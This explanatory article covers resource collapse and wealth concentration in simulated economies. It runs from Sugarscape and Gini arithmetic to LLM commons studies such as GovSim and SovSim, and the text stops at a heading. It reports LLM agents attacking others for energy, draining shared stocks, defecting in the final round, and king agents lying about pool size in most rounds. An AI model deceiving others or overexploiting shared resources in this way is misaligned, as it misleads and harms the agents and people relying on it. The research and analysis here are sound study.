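# Resource collapse, hoarding and wealth concentration in simulated economies of AI agents

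## Simulated economies, the agents in them and the measures used

An agent economy is a simulation in which several software agents earn, hold, spend or extract resources under fixed rules. The resource may be sugar on a grid, energy in a shared battery or money, and there may be four agents or several hundred. Social scientists have built such economies since at least the 1990s to learn how individual behaviour produces large-scale patterns such as unequal wealth. Many of the agents are now large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, and researchers also want to know how these models behave when they must share a scarce resource.

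In many of the simulated societies, agents exhaust the resource they live on, pile up holdings they never use, or let a few agents end up with nearly everything. How to interpret such an outcome depends on its cause. The designer's rules may have made it unavoidable, the incentives may have rewarded each agent for overuse, or the agents may have chosen badly when a better option was available. The final balances can look the same in all three cases, so identifying the cause requires examining how the simulation works.

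### One round of an agent economy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, built an economy in which LLM agents live on a grid of 30 by 30 cells, some of which hold energy that grows back over time. At each step an agent receives a description of the five-by-five block of cells around it, including any energy and other agents there. It then chooses to move, stay, share energy, attack another agent and take its energy, or reproduce. The program subtracts the energy the action uses (2 units for moving, 1 for staying put, 150 for reproducing), adds whatever the agent gathered and updates the map. Energy carries over between steps, and an agent whose energy reaches zero dies and leaves the simulation.

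Other economies use this cycle with different details. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) puts 100 LLM agents into a model of a lakeside district in Pokhara, Nepal, where they work shifts, run businesses and buy food. Each agent acts in its own time within a simulated hour instead of waiting for a common turn. Timing can affect the result because an agent that reaches a resource first leaves less for the next.

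### Fixed rules: Sugarscape

The simplest agents follow a rule that the designer wrote. Epstein and Axtell, in *Growing Artificial Societies* (1996), introduced the classic example, Sugarscape, in which agents move over a landscape and eat the sugar that grows there. A later mathematical analysis, *Epstein and Axtell's Sugarscape*, gives the exact version that the two used to study wealth. The world is a 50-by-50 grid whose opposite edges join up. Each cell has a fixed capacity of 0 to 4 units of sugar, with two rich peaks surrounded by barren land. Each of the 250 agents draws its traits at random: a vision of 1 to 6 cells, a metabolism (the sugar it burns per step) of 1 to 4 units, a starting store of 5 to 25 units and a maximum age of 60 to 100 steps.

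At the start of each step, every cell gains one unit of sugar, up to its capacity. The agents then act in random order. Each moves to the free cell with the most sugar within its vision, takes all the sugar there and burns the amount its metabolism requires. If this leaves its store empty, it dies. At the end of the step, a new agent with random traits replaces each one that has died of hunger or old age.

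An agent that starts a step with 5 units in store, burns 2 and finds a cell with 4 ends the step with 7. If it instead burns 4 per step and sees no cell with more than 1, it has 2 units left after one step and dies on the next.

These rules produce a very unequal society. In Runestone Academy's *Wealth Inequality*, a textbook chapter that rebuilds the model, the median agent holds about 20 units after 500 steps, a quarter of the agents hold more than about 40, and the richest has over 150. Epstein and Axtell observed in *Growing Artificial Societies* that the wealthiest agents tend to have sharp vision and a low metabolism, to be born high on the sugar peaks, and to live long. They also found that income was much less skewed than wealth, which makes sense because a modest surplus at every step adds up over a lifetime and the model sets no limit on what an agent may store.

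The inequality in this version comes from the rules and the random draw of traits. It cannot come from exchange, because agents do not trade, lend or steal. It does not come from the starting positions either, because *Epstein and Axtell's Sugarscape* proves that the long-run distribution of wealth is the same whatever the initial state. The designer chose the rule that always sends an agent to the richest free cell, and the agent cannot choose a better one.

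### Learned policies and language models

Reinforcement learning gives agents more freedom, because the designer writes a reward instead of rules for moving or harvesting. The reward is a number that goes up when an agent does something the designer wants, such as collecting food. Over many practice runs, the learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, its way of turning observations into actions, so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cites the commons-harvest tasks of Pérolat and colleagues (2017) and Leibo and colleagues (2021) as examples. When trained agents exhaust a resource, the reward is an obvious possible cause, because it may go up with each agent's own harvest without going down for the damage to others. Too little training is another possible cause.

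An LLM agent starts with habits from its training text and receives its role in words. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an agent that plans, acts through the tools available to it and observes the outcome, in a repeating loop. Software called the harness turns the model's text into actions and the outcomes back into text. The model normally stays the same during a run, and only its prompt and memory change. Masumori and Ikegami let their agents carry notes forward for three steps.

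A few words in the prompt can change how such agents behave. In one test, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy anywhere else. With identical stocks and costs, GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials under the plain prompt and in 16.7% when the prompt presented the situation as a game. The size of the gap is uncertain, because every percentage in that test is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests very few trials.

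When Regmi and colleagues replaced Qwen3.8-27B with gpt-oss-20b in the same town, median wealth fell by 22.9% and inequality rose slightly. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect, but with only six matched pairs of runs, the experiment could have missed a moderate one. Some of the difference between the models arose because gpt-oss-20b was worse at using the controls, and its economic actions failed more than twice as often. Early on, a fault in the software serving gpt-oss-20b had corrupted 16% to 35% of its actions before the researchers fixed it. Anyone looking only at the agents' balances could have mistaken that fault for poor judgement.

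### Stocks, sources, sinks and transfers

A stock is the amount of a resource or of money present at a given moment. A source adds to it, a sink removes from it, and a transfer moves some of it from one agent to another. For the economy as a whole:

stock next round = stock this round + sources − sinks

Transfers between agents do not change the total stock of resources, because one agent receives what another pays. In Sugarscape, regrowth adds sugar and metabolism removes it. The total also changes when an agent dies, because its store vanishes and its replacement brings 5 to 25 new units. The basic model has no transfers. Epstein and Axtell added them later with a second good, spice, and a rule for barter. They report in *Growing Artificial Societies* that trade let the landscape support more agents and also made wealth more unequal.

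An economy strictly conserves money when transfers are its only flows, so an agent can gain only what another loses. The teaching model *Wealth Distribution in a Transfer Economy* works this way. All agents start with equal wealth, each one that has any wealth gives a small gift to a random recipient every period, and inequality emerges by chance. When sources add more than sinks remove, every agent can grow richer even as the gap between them widens. When there is a sink but no source, the supply eventually runs out. In Masumori and Ikegami's test, each of the two agents had 20 units and would have used them up in 20 steps by standing still.

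The Pokhara town conserves money in a looser sense. Tourists bring money in and a government account takes money out, but a ledger records every change in the total. Regmi and colleagues checked the total against the agents' individual balances at 41,328 recorded moments across 91 runs and found no discrepancy. Without such a ledger, a researcher could not tell whether an agent's wealth fell because of spending, a fee or a programming error.

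### Three outcomes under the name of collapse

Writers use "collapse" for at least three different things, and a simulation can suffer one of them without the others.

*Resource collapse* is the fall of a shared stock below the level from which the simulation lets it recover. A stock that is low but can still recover is only depleted. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues observed depletion when they gave four LLM agents a shared energy reserve that regrows. Under their harshest scarcity, the average reserve dropped within five to seven rounds below the level at which regrowth is fastest. The researchers measured the effects on fallback energy, deep discharge and lost storage capacity, but not deaths. Resource collapse cannot happen in the original Sugarscape, because a bare cell regains a unit of sugar at the next step however often agents strip it.

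*Population collapse* is the death, bankruptcy or deactivation of all or most of the agents. In Runestone Academy's *Sugarscape*, which does not replace dead agents, the population falls only part of the way, from 400 to about 250, the number that the regrowing sugar can feed. With replacement switched on, the population stays at 250, so a headcount does not show deaths by starvation. A case mentioned in Epstein and Axtell's *Growing Artificial Societies* suggests that collapse can depend on the agents themselves. In a 1992 model by Ackley and Littman, a population of very capable but fiercely competitive agents stayed small and finally died out, while less capable agents in the same environment survived indefinitely.

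The third outcome is an economy in which *exchange has stopped*, though the resource is intact and the agents are alive. The Pokhara town comes close to this. Agents given 5,000 rupees still held 96.7% of it after 311 simulated hours. Regmi and colleagues write that the money "stops moving", which is somewhat too strong. Exchange had become very slow, but agents still attempted about 1,300 purchases in a typical two-week run, roughly one per agent per day, and most succeeded. The designers acknowledge that their own setup may explain part of the slowdown, since menu prices were sticky from the outset.

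*You Only Align Once* (2026) describes a version of Sugarscape with LLM agents in which half the population burns mostly sugar and half mostly spice, so survival depends on trade, and either side may break a deal after agreeing to it. The experiment separately records the share of interactions that end in a completed trade and the share of deaths from old age rather than hunger. Agents can score well on one measure and badly on the other, for instance if they honour every deal but make too few to feed themselves.

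### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few agents hold most of the wealth. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents hold the same amount and close to 1 when one agent holds everything. To compute it, rank the n agents from poorest to richest, call their holdings x₁ to xₙ and their total T. In the form that the tutorial *The Emergence of Inequality* uses:

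G = 2 × (1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + n·xₙ) / (n × T) − (n + 1) / n

For example, five agents might hold 2, 4, 6, 8 and 80 units, 100 in all. Multiplying each holding by its rank, from poorest to richest, and adding the results gives 2 + 8 + 18 + 32 + 400 = 460. The Gini coefficient is therefore (2 × 460)/(5 × 100) − 6/5 = 1.84 − 1.20 = 0.64.

How high a coefficient of 0.64 is depends on the size of the group. If one of the five agents held all 100 units, the sum would be 500 and the coefficient would be 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, the maximum for five agents. The maximum for n agents is (n − 1)/n, or 0.99 for 100 agents, so 0.64 is closer to the maximum in a group of five than in a group of 100.

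If the holdings are instead 0, 0, 0, 40 and 60, the sum is again 160 + 300 = 460 and the coefficient is again 0.64. But the richest agent owns 80% of the wealth in the first economy and 60% in the second, where three agents have nothing. The coefficient alone is therefore not enough to tell whether an economy has one dominant owner or two rich agents, so the share of the richest agent, or of the richest tenth in a larger population, should be reported with it. Regmi and colleagues report both. Between their two-week runs and their only 26-week run, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.672 to 0.643, about 4%, while the share of the richest tenth fell from 57.7% to 51.2%, about 11%.

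Deaths distort the measure. If the two poorest agents in the first example starve and the program stops counting them, the remaining holdings of 6, 8 and 80 give a coefficient of 0.52, and the economy appears to have become more equal. Counting the dead as agents with nothing gives 0.71. A study in which agents can die has to state whether it counts the dead.

The coefficient and the top share do not show whether the same agents stay rich, so Regmi and colleagues correlated each agent's wealth rank at the start with its rank at the end. The correlation was 0.964 after two weeks, 0.832 after twelve weeks and 0.752 in the 26-week run, so a short simulation can make wealth ranks look more permanent than they are.

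### Why the question matters for deployed agents

AI agents doing real work already compete for shared resources. On 15 April 2026 Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *HiveMind*, ran eleven coding agents through a single account with an AI provider. Three failed with connection errors, wasting about 135,000 tokens (the units of text for which providers charge). The researchers blame a lack of coordination, since the service could have handled all eleven in sequence, and they say that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented the failures. The paper's much higher failure rates, 72% to 100%, come from a mock server whose limits and errors the researchers set themselves. Competition between agents can also harm outsiders. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that LLM crawlers competing for training data knocked some small code-hosting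 sites offline.

These resources differ in whether overuse affects later supply. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) models agents that each decide, without communicating, whether to request a unit of something with a fixed capacity per time step, such as bandwidth or computing power. Too many requests overload the system in that step, but the capacity is available again in the next. A rate limit works in much the same way. Overusing an energy store can reduce later supply, because energy the agents draw tonight is unavailable tomorrow and deep discharge may shrink the store's capacity. Simulations of a regrowing stock are therefore more directly relevant to energy reserves than to rate limits.

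Wealth could also become concentrated in real markets of AI agents. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect agents to trade with one another on behalf of people, with unequal budgets, computing power and information. In early studies they cite, more capable assistants tended to negotiate better deals for their users, and a small advantage could compound over many fast transactions. They also warn that a crisis among the agents could spread to the human economy wherever the two are closely linked.

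## How a shared resource is run down to collapse

A shared stock shrinks when its users take more in a round than grows back. How much they can safely take, and how quickly the stock disappears if they take more, depends on the growth rule the designer chose, and two rules are common.

### Capped doubling and logistic growth

Under capped doubling, whatever the users leave behind doubles at the end of the round, up to the carrying capacity K, the largest stock the resource can reach:

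next stock = min(K, 2 × (stock − harvest))

If users take half the stock, the remaining half doubles back to the original amount. The maximum sustainable yield, the largest harvest they can repeat without shrinking the stock, is therefore half the capacity K, and it is available only while the stock is full. With a capacity of 100 and five agents, that is 50 units a round, or 10 each.

If each agent takes 10 units per round, 50 units remain after every harvest and the stock doubles back to 100. If each takes 12, the first harvest removes 60 units, and the remaining 40 double to 80. The second harvest leaves 20, which double to 40. In the third round the agents try to take 60 units, but only 40 are left, so the stock is exhausted.

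Small errors grow under this rule. Suppose all five agents take 10 units each round, except that one takes 11 in the first. The second round then starts at 98 units instead of 100. The shortfall doubles each round, so the stock falls to 96, 92, 84, 68 and 36, and runs out in round seven. The agents could make up the shortfall by harvesting 48 units instead of 50 in the second round, but only if at least one of them noticed it and took less.

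Fisheries models more often use logistic growth:

growth per round = r × stock × (1 − stock/K)

Here r is the growth rate of a very small stock. A small stock grows slowly because it has few members to reproduce, and a stock near capacity grows slowly because it has little room left. For a stock of size S, growth is rS − rS²/K. It peaks where its slope, r − 2rS/K, is zero, which is at S = K/2, or half of capacity. The maximum sustainable yield is therefore r × K/2 × 1/2 = rK/4. With K = 100 and r = 1, a stock of 50 yields 25 units a round, while a stock of 20 or 80 grows by only 16.

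Users who take 30 units a round from this logistic stock exceed the maximum yield by 20%, as did the agents who took 12 instead of 10. A full stock falls from 100 to 70, 61, 55, 50, 45, 39, 33, 25 and 14, then runs out in the tenth round. The decline slows near 50, where growth is fastest, and then speeds up. A small drop in the stock also does far less harm here. If the stock drops from 50 to 49 and users harvest exactly 25, it loses only about another hundredth of a unit in the next round.

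An agent that fails under capped doubling has therefore had much less time to correct itself than one that fails under this logistic rule. Under both formulas, any remaining stock grows back once harvesting stops, so designers add a point of no return separately, for instance by declaring a stock below 5 units dead.

### Why users take too much

H. Scott Gordon's *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954) explains why boat owners who compete for the same fish can end up making no profit. More boats join as long as a day's fishing brings in more than it costs. Each owner considers his own catch and costs, but ignores how his fishing thins the stock for everyone else. Economists call this situation open access and use it as a benchmark. They compare it with what a social planner would do, meaning an imagined decision maker who chooses for all users to maximise their total benefit.

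The logistic stock above can illustrate the difference. Suppose that a day's fishing by one boat catches 1% of the stock and costs 0.2, and that a unit of fish sells for 1. If the stock is to stay level, the catch must equal the growth, which gives these steady states:

| | Stock | Boat-days per round | Catch | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social planner | 60 | 40 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Maximum sustainable yield | 50 | 50 | 25 | 10 | 15 |
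| Open access | 20 | 80 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

Under open access, the boats do twice as much fishing as the planner would allow but catch only two thirds as much fish. The planner keeps the stock above 50 because fish are cheaper to catch when they are plentiful. The stock survives open access in this example because boats stay in port when it falls below 20, where a day's fishing costs more than it earns. In many simulations harvesting costs nothing, so agents don't have this reason to stop.

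Garrett Hardin made the same point about a pasture in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds and bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing. In the lake with five agents, an extra unit is worth 1 to the agent that takes it, but the group loses 2 units in the next round. If all five cut back equally to restore the lake, the taker loses 0.4, for a net gain of 0.6, while the other four lose 1.6 between them. A sole owner would bear the whole loss of 2, and so would not take the extra unit.

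Even a sole owner would take the unit now, though, if a unit next round were worth less than half a unit now. In *The Great Fish War* (1980), David Levhari and Leonard Mirman worked out how the weight given to the future interacts with rivalry. Two countries fish one stock, and each plans indefinitely ahead. Next season's stock is the amount of fish left in the water raised to a power α between 0 and 1. Each country's benefit is the logarithm of its catch, and it multiplies next season's benefit by a weight β. A planner acting for both countries leaves a share αβ of the stock in the water, while two rivals leave only αβ/(2 − αβ). If αβ is 0.8, the planner leaves 80% and the rivals 67%. If it is 0.4, the shares are 40% and 25%. Caring more about the future leaves more fish in the water in both cases, but the rivals still take more than the planner. Their stock ends up smaller than the planner's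 but does not die out, because very small stocks recover fast in this model.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied to the pessimists with field evidence. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she described Swiss alpine meadows, Japanese village forests and Spanish irrigation canals that their users had managed together for centuries. These communities set limits on use, watched one another and punished offenders, usually mildly at first. Hardin's herdsmen had no way to do these things. Ostrom also described commons that failed, and she argued that users can often avoid ruin with suitable institutions.

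### GovSim and its results from 2024

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested LLM agents on this problem with a simulation called GovSim. In each of its three scenarios, five agents running on the same model share a resource for twelve rounds, or "months". In the fishery, the agents catch fish from a lake that holds up to 100 tons. In the pasture, they choose how many flocks to graze on 100 hectares of grass. In the pollution scenario, they own factories, and each pallet of widgets they make pollutes 1% of the clean water in a river. In all three, the remaining stock doubles after each round, up to a cap, but collapses permanently if it falls below 5 units.

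Every month the agents privately choose how much to take, and the program carries out all the choices at once. If the requests exceed the stock, the program hands it out unit by unit at random. A moderator then announces what each agent took, and the agents discuss it freely before the remaining stock doubles. The agents can object to a heavy user but cannot fine or exclude one, so GovSim has the monitoring that Ostrom described without the sanctions. Each fisherman's goal in the prompt is to optimise his income "in the long run over many months", with no mention of a final month.

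Collapse is avoidable in this design, because 10 units each would keep the stock full and no agent needs to consume anything to stay alive. Even so, most models failed. Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each scenario and counted the share of runs in which the stock lasted all twelve months. Of the sixteen models in their results, eleven never managed it once, and most of those emptied the stock in the first month. The other five did as follows:

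| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53.3% |
| Claude-3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |

The best survival rate, 53.3%, is eight runs out of fifteen, one more than Claude-3 Opus achieved. These figures are dated, since the newest model tested is from May 2024. The differences between scenarios are still informative because all three use the same arithmetic. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery was easier because the agents had to think about only one quantity, fish, while in the other scenarios they had to relate two, such as sheep and grass.

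Some models avoided collapse by fishing more cautiously than they needed to. GPT-4o kept the lake from collapsing in every run but caught only about 71 of the 120 tons available per agent over the year. GPT-4-turbo caught 109 tons.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery scenario with three runs per model. Every model tested in both studies passed or failed as before, and GPT-4o again caught about 71 tons per agent. Among the newly added models, DeepSeek-V3 kept the fish stock from collapsing all year and caught 119 tons per agent, while GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month. The study did not repeat the pasture or pollution scenarios, where the original results were worst.

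### Greed, arithmetic or foresight

Greed does not explain an empty lake well, because agents catch more over a year if they show restraint. When five agents empty the lake in the first month, they get 20 tons each, compared with 120 each for a year of restraint. Even an agent that took everything the others left, while they kept to 10 tons each, would get only 60. A selfish agent that looked a few months ahead might raise its catch by a ton or two, for the reason Hardin gave, but it would not destroy the lake while the others held back. It would have reason to do so if it expected them to empty the lake anyway.

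Perhaps the models could not work out the safe amount. Piatti and colleagues tested this outside the game with four sets of 150 questions. In one set, the model had to calculate the largest catch that would keep the stock level, assuming that everyone caught the same amount. In others, it had to predict next month's stock or choose its own catch. Scores on all four sets rose with survival time in the game, most closely for the set in which the model chose a catch (R² = 0.92, where 1 is a perfect fit). That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the question was nearly the same as the one the agents faced in the first month.

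Llama-3-70B gave the correct safe catch in every fishery question, and in 97% of those about pasture and pollution. When asked only how much it would take, it chose a sustainable amount in 4% of fishery cases, 0% of pasture cases and 3% of pollution cases. It could calculate a safe amount when asked, but rarely kept to one when choosing how much to take. Weaker models such as Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B got almost none of the safe-catch questions right, so poor arithmetic is enough to explain their unsustainable choices.

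Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the agents' inability to think through the long-term effects of greedy actions. To test a remedy, they used universalization, an idea from moral philosophy that means asking what would happen if everybody did the same. They added one sentence to each agent's memory stating that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink next month. Average survival time rose by four months and the catch by 29 units per agent. Claude-3 Haiku went from emptying the lake at once to preserving it in all five runs, and GPT-4o now survived in every run of every scenario.

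The sentence also included the actual limit, however, which was 10 tons each when the lake was full. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the arithmetic from that of the moral perspective. The result is still evidence against a fixed preference for taking as much as possible, since an agent with that preference would have no reason to respond to a warning about next month. The hint did not always prevent collapse. With it, Llama-3-70B survived every run of the fishery and pollution scenarios but still emptied the pasture in the first month.

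In the reproduction, GPT-4o-mini went from collapse in the first month without the hint to a perfect score of 120 tons per agent with it. Curvo and colleagues also changed the story but kept the mathematics. The agents now share a house where trash accumulates, and each must spend time and resources removing it before the house becomes unlivable. Nearly every model lasted the full twelve months in this version, including Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o-mini, which had all failed in the lake version.

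Curvo and colleagues suggest that agents did better in the house than at the lake because of loss aversion, the tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to achieve a gain. They also noticed that agents sometimes discussed taking turns in the house but never at the lake, and think the models may have learned this from texts about household chores. Another possibility is that the models tend to name large numbers. A model with that habit would fail at the lake, where taking a lot of fish hurts the group, and pass in the house, where removing a lot of trash helps it. Whatever the explanation, the result is evidence against treating survival in the fishery as a measure of a model's general willingness to cooperate.

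### What communication adds

Agents in GovSim first talk after the first harvest, so models that empty the stock in that harvest never get to use the discussion. Piatti and colleagues therefore tested the effect of removing discussion only on the four models that had survived in more than 10% of runs. Without discussion, the share of choices above the sustainable limit rose by 22 percentage points. Average survival time fell by about one month, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.109).

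The effect of discussion on GPT-4o's results depended on the scenario. In the fishery, the model preserved the lake for twelve months with or without discussion. Removing discussion cut the resource's survival from 6.6 months to 4.0 in the pasture scenario and from 9.2 to 2.4 in the pollution scenario. When agents talked, a little over half of what they said was negotiation, and in most conversations they agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one.

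Agreements like these held up only partly against an agent with different aims. In another test, a newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents after they had had three months to settle into a routine. Its prompt said that it did not care whether any fish remained and just wanted to make money. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. Every fishery run still survived, and in at least one the original agents persuaded the newcomer to limit itself to a normal catch, but every pasture and pollution run collapsed. This is the clearest case in GovSim of a collapse caused by an agent's motive, which the researchers had written into its prompt.

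Curvo and colleagues tested groups of mixed ability, made up of GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 agents. With one GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents, all three runs lasted the year. With two, one run in three did, and with three, the fish were gone in the first month. The GPT-4o-mini agents reduced their catch once the others had explained the problem. In one exchange, an agent that had caught 20 tons agreed to take 10 from then on, as long as the others did too. But in groups with several GPT-4o-mini agents, the first harvest did too much damage for an agreement to repair.

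Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, removed communication and used a newer model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, released in February 2026. They ran 50 games in each of GovSim's three scenarios. Their survival figure appears to be the average share of the twelve rounds that the stock lasted, because a method that emptied the stock in the first round of every game scored 8.3%, or one twelfth. The survival figure in the table above is a different measure.

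With a standard prompt that asks the agent to reason and then act, the stock lasted for 26.5% of the simulation, or about three rounds. In the fishery it lasted between five and six rounds, whereas GPT-4o, an older model, had sustained the stock there for all twelve without communication. The prompts and settings differed, so the two results are not directly comparable, but being newer did not ensure that a model could sustain the stock.

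Yuan and colleagues then changed only the instructions for reasoning. One version, based on theory of mind, told each agent to predict what the others would do and choose its best response. Survival rose only to 32.2%. The researchers explain that an agent which predicts heavy harvesting by the others has a reason to harvest first. Open access creates the same incentive, but here the agent making the prediction is a copy of the same model as the others.

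In the version that gives the paper its name, each agent instead reads its own label (A0 to A4) and the shared situation. It works out whether the task requires the agents to do the same thing or to divide something up, then takes the part for its label. Survival rose to 85.2% overall (99.0% in the fishery, 84.5% in pollution and 72.0% in the pasture). Together, the agents collected an average of 400 of a possible 600 units, compared with 155 under the standard prompt.

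Yuan and colleagues also removed parts of the instructions to see which mattered. Without the step in which agents consider their role, survival dropped to 58.1%. The agents still divided the stock, but they divided all of it instead of only the part that would grow back. With a full lake, each share would be 20 tons instead of 10. The model, the payoffs and the ban on communication stayed the same, so the large gain must come from how the agents reasoned. The instructions steered them towards sharing by describing a contested resource as something to divide. But the agents still had to work out how much to take, which makes this better evidence about foresight than the universalization hint.

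### Equal agents and unequal power

All the agents in these experiments had the same rights. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gives agents unequal rights in a simulation called SovSim, which is based on a laboratory experiment that Cox, Ostrom and Walker ran with people in 2011. Four agents share a pool of $120 for twelve rounds. In each round, each agent can take up to $30 in steps of $3, and the remainder then doubles, to a maximum of $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool is gone.

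The payoff differs from GovSim's in an important way. An agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves in the pool:

payoff = amount taken/3 + amount left/4

Taking a dollar therefore gains the agent 1/3 and costs it 1/4, a net gain of 1/12. The other three agents lose 1/4 each, so the group loses 2/3 overall. A social planner would take nothing and earn the group 120 a round, or 1,440 over the game. Taking half the pool every round also preserves it but earns only 960. Borah's efficiency score nevertheless treats the half-pool harvest as ideal. GPT-5 got a perfect score but earned an average of 925, while GPT-4o scored 0.81 and earned 1,052.

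Borah tested eleven models, with five runs of each game. In the first game all four agents are equal. In the second, one of them is a boss, who moves last and sees what the others took but has the same $30 limit. A king also moves last and may take everything that remains. In the final version the king announces the size of the pool to the others beforehand and may lie about it. The share of runs that lasted twelve rounds, for the six models that Borah reports in most detail, was:

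| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Equal agents mostly kept the pool near capacity. Across all eleven models, the survival rate was 34.5% lower with a boss, 72.7% lower with a king and 87.3% lower with a king who could lie. In the six models above, kings who could lie announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. The figure was usually too low, which encouraged the others to take less.

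GPT-4o-mini emptied the GovSim lake in a month but preserved the SovSim pool in every run with equal agents. This may be because SovSim agents all gain something from what they leave behind, while in GovSim they gain only from what they catch. SovSim's prompt also states the payoff formula. The good results with equal agents in 2026 therefore don't prove that newer models have solved the problem of collapse in GovSim.

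Some agents also preserved the pool only until the final round, when they had nothing more to gain from protecting it. SovSim tells the agents how many rounds remain. Llama-3.3-70B earned exactly 920 in every run with equal agents, which is what four agents earn if they take $15 each for eleven rounds and then the full $30 each in the twelfth. This also matches the one round in twelve in which they exceeded their fair share.

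The role names do not seem to cause the collapses. Borah reran the king game with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini under neutral labels such as "Agent D", and the results barely changed. Kings' behaviour also varied by model. In the first round, GPT-4o kings took $17.40 on average, close to the $18.16 that human kings took in the 2011 experiment, while GPT-4o-mini kings took $72.60. The human kings played only one round, though, so they had no future income to lose, whereas GPT-4o kings risked theirs by taking a similar amount.

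Borah finds that the more of the remaining pool a boss or king took, the sooner the pool collapsed (a correlation of −0.86 across the eleven models), and concludes that the powerful agent's behaviour, not a failure of reasoning, was the cause. The correlation is partly built into the game, since a king who takes nearly everything ends the game by definition. The incentives also make simple selfishness a poor explanation. Suppose the three other agents take $15 each, leaving $75. A king who also takes $15 earns 20, and the pool recovers. A king who takes all $75 earns 25 and ends the game. If he does this in the first round, he gains 5 but gives up 20 in each of the eleven remaining rounds, 220 in all. A selfish king with foresight would wait until the last round to take everything, as the kings did in the GPT-4o and o3 runs that Borah shows surviving to the end.

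The models that failed could do this reasoning in separate quizzes of 50 questions. All six predicted the size of the next pool almost perfectly, and they preferred a sustainable strategy to an immediate grab in 92% to 96% of cases. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount every time in the quizzes, but as king in the game it took 96% of what the others had left, and the pool collapsed in the first round of every run.

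## Scarcity set by the designer: what is feasible and what is not

The agents in GovSim's basic game don't need to eat, so they can always save the lake by taking less. Many designers add a need, an amount that each agent must obtain every round to stay alive. An economy with needs can fail however well its agents behave. Before running any agents, a researcher can often work out whether failure is avoidable.

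### The demand-to-yield ratio

The calculation starts from a simple ratio:

demand-to-yield ratio = total need per round / maximum sustainable yield

An outcome is feasible if the agents could achieve it through at least one permitted course of action. Suppose five agents need 7 fish each, or 35 a round, and share a lake that holds at most 100 fish and whose stock doubles after each harvest. The maximum sustainable yield is 50 fish a round, so the ratio of need to yield is 0.7. When the ratio is below 1, the group can feed everyone while it recovers from a mistake. At exactly 1, it can feed everyone only by keeping the stock at its most productive level. Above 1, feeding everyone indefinitely is not feasible.

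A ratio above 1 does not always make failure inevitable. In a short simulation, the agents may be able to live off the existing stock until the end. They may also be able to reduce their needs, as in the shared energy reserve that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues built. After using their own daytime surplus, the four agents together still lacked 11 kWh a night. The researchers set the ratio at 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 by varying only how fast the reserve regrew. They measured the shortfall as how far the reserve fell below its most productive level, averaged over 24 rounds. For the three models tested, the shortfall was zero at a ratio of 0.8 and at most 0.5% at 1.0, but 13% to 36% at 1.1 and 39% to 58% at 1.2. At 1.2, the reserve ran practically empty in 29 of 30 runs.

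At a ratio of 1.2, the agents had to make a small sacrifice, but they could have avoided depleting the reserve. It regrows by at most 9.17 kWh a round, which is 1.83 kWh less than the 11 kWh the group needs from it. That shortfall is less than 5% of the 40 kWh the four agents use each night, and they were free to switch off flexible demand. An empty reserve does not regrow at all, so the shortfall becomes the full 11 kWh. The runs at 0.8 and 1.0 show that the prompt did not by itself make the agents drain the reserve.

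### Scarcity of stock, earnings and endowment

The ratio applies to a stock that regrows. Agents can also run short because they have too few ways to earn. In *The Energy Society* (2026), LLM agents earn energy by solving problems from a new list of jobs each day, and agents that solve the same job split the reward. Taking a job today doesn't leave fewer for tomorrow, so restraint doesn't help, but spreading out over different jobs does. But if all the jobs together provide less energy than the agents use, their savings will shrink even when every answer is right.

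A third possibility is that the agents have only what they started with. In a two-agent test, Masumori and Ikegami gave the pair 40 units of energy in total and no source of more, so both deaths were inevitable and the agents could choose only who died first. If both stand still, they live for 20 steps. If one kills the other at the start and takes its energy, the survivor can live for about 40. In either case, the agents get about 40 steps of life between them.

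The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that people can starve while food is available, because they have lost the work or goods they would exchange for it. A simulated famine therefore does not prove that the total supply was too small.

### Working out the best possible result

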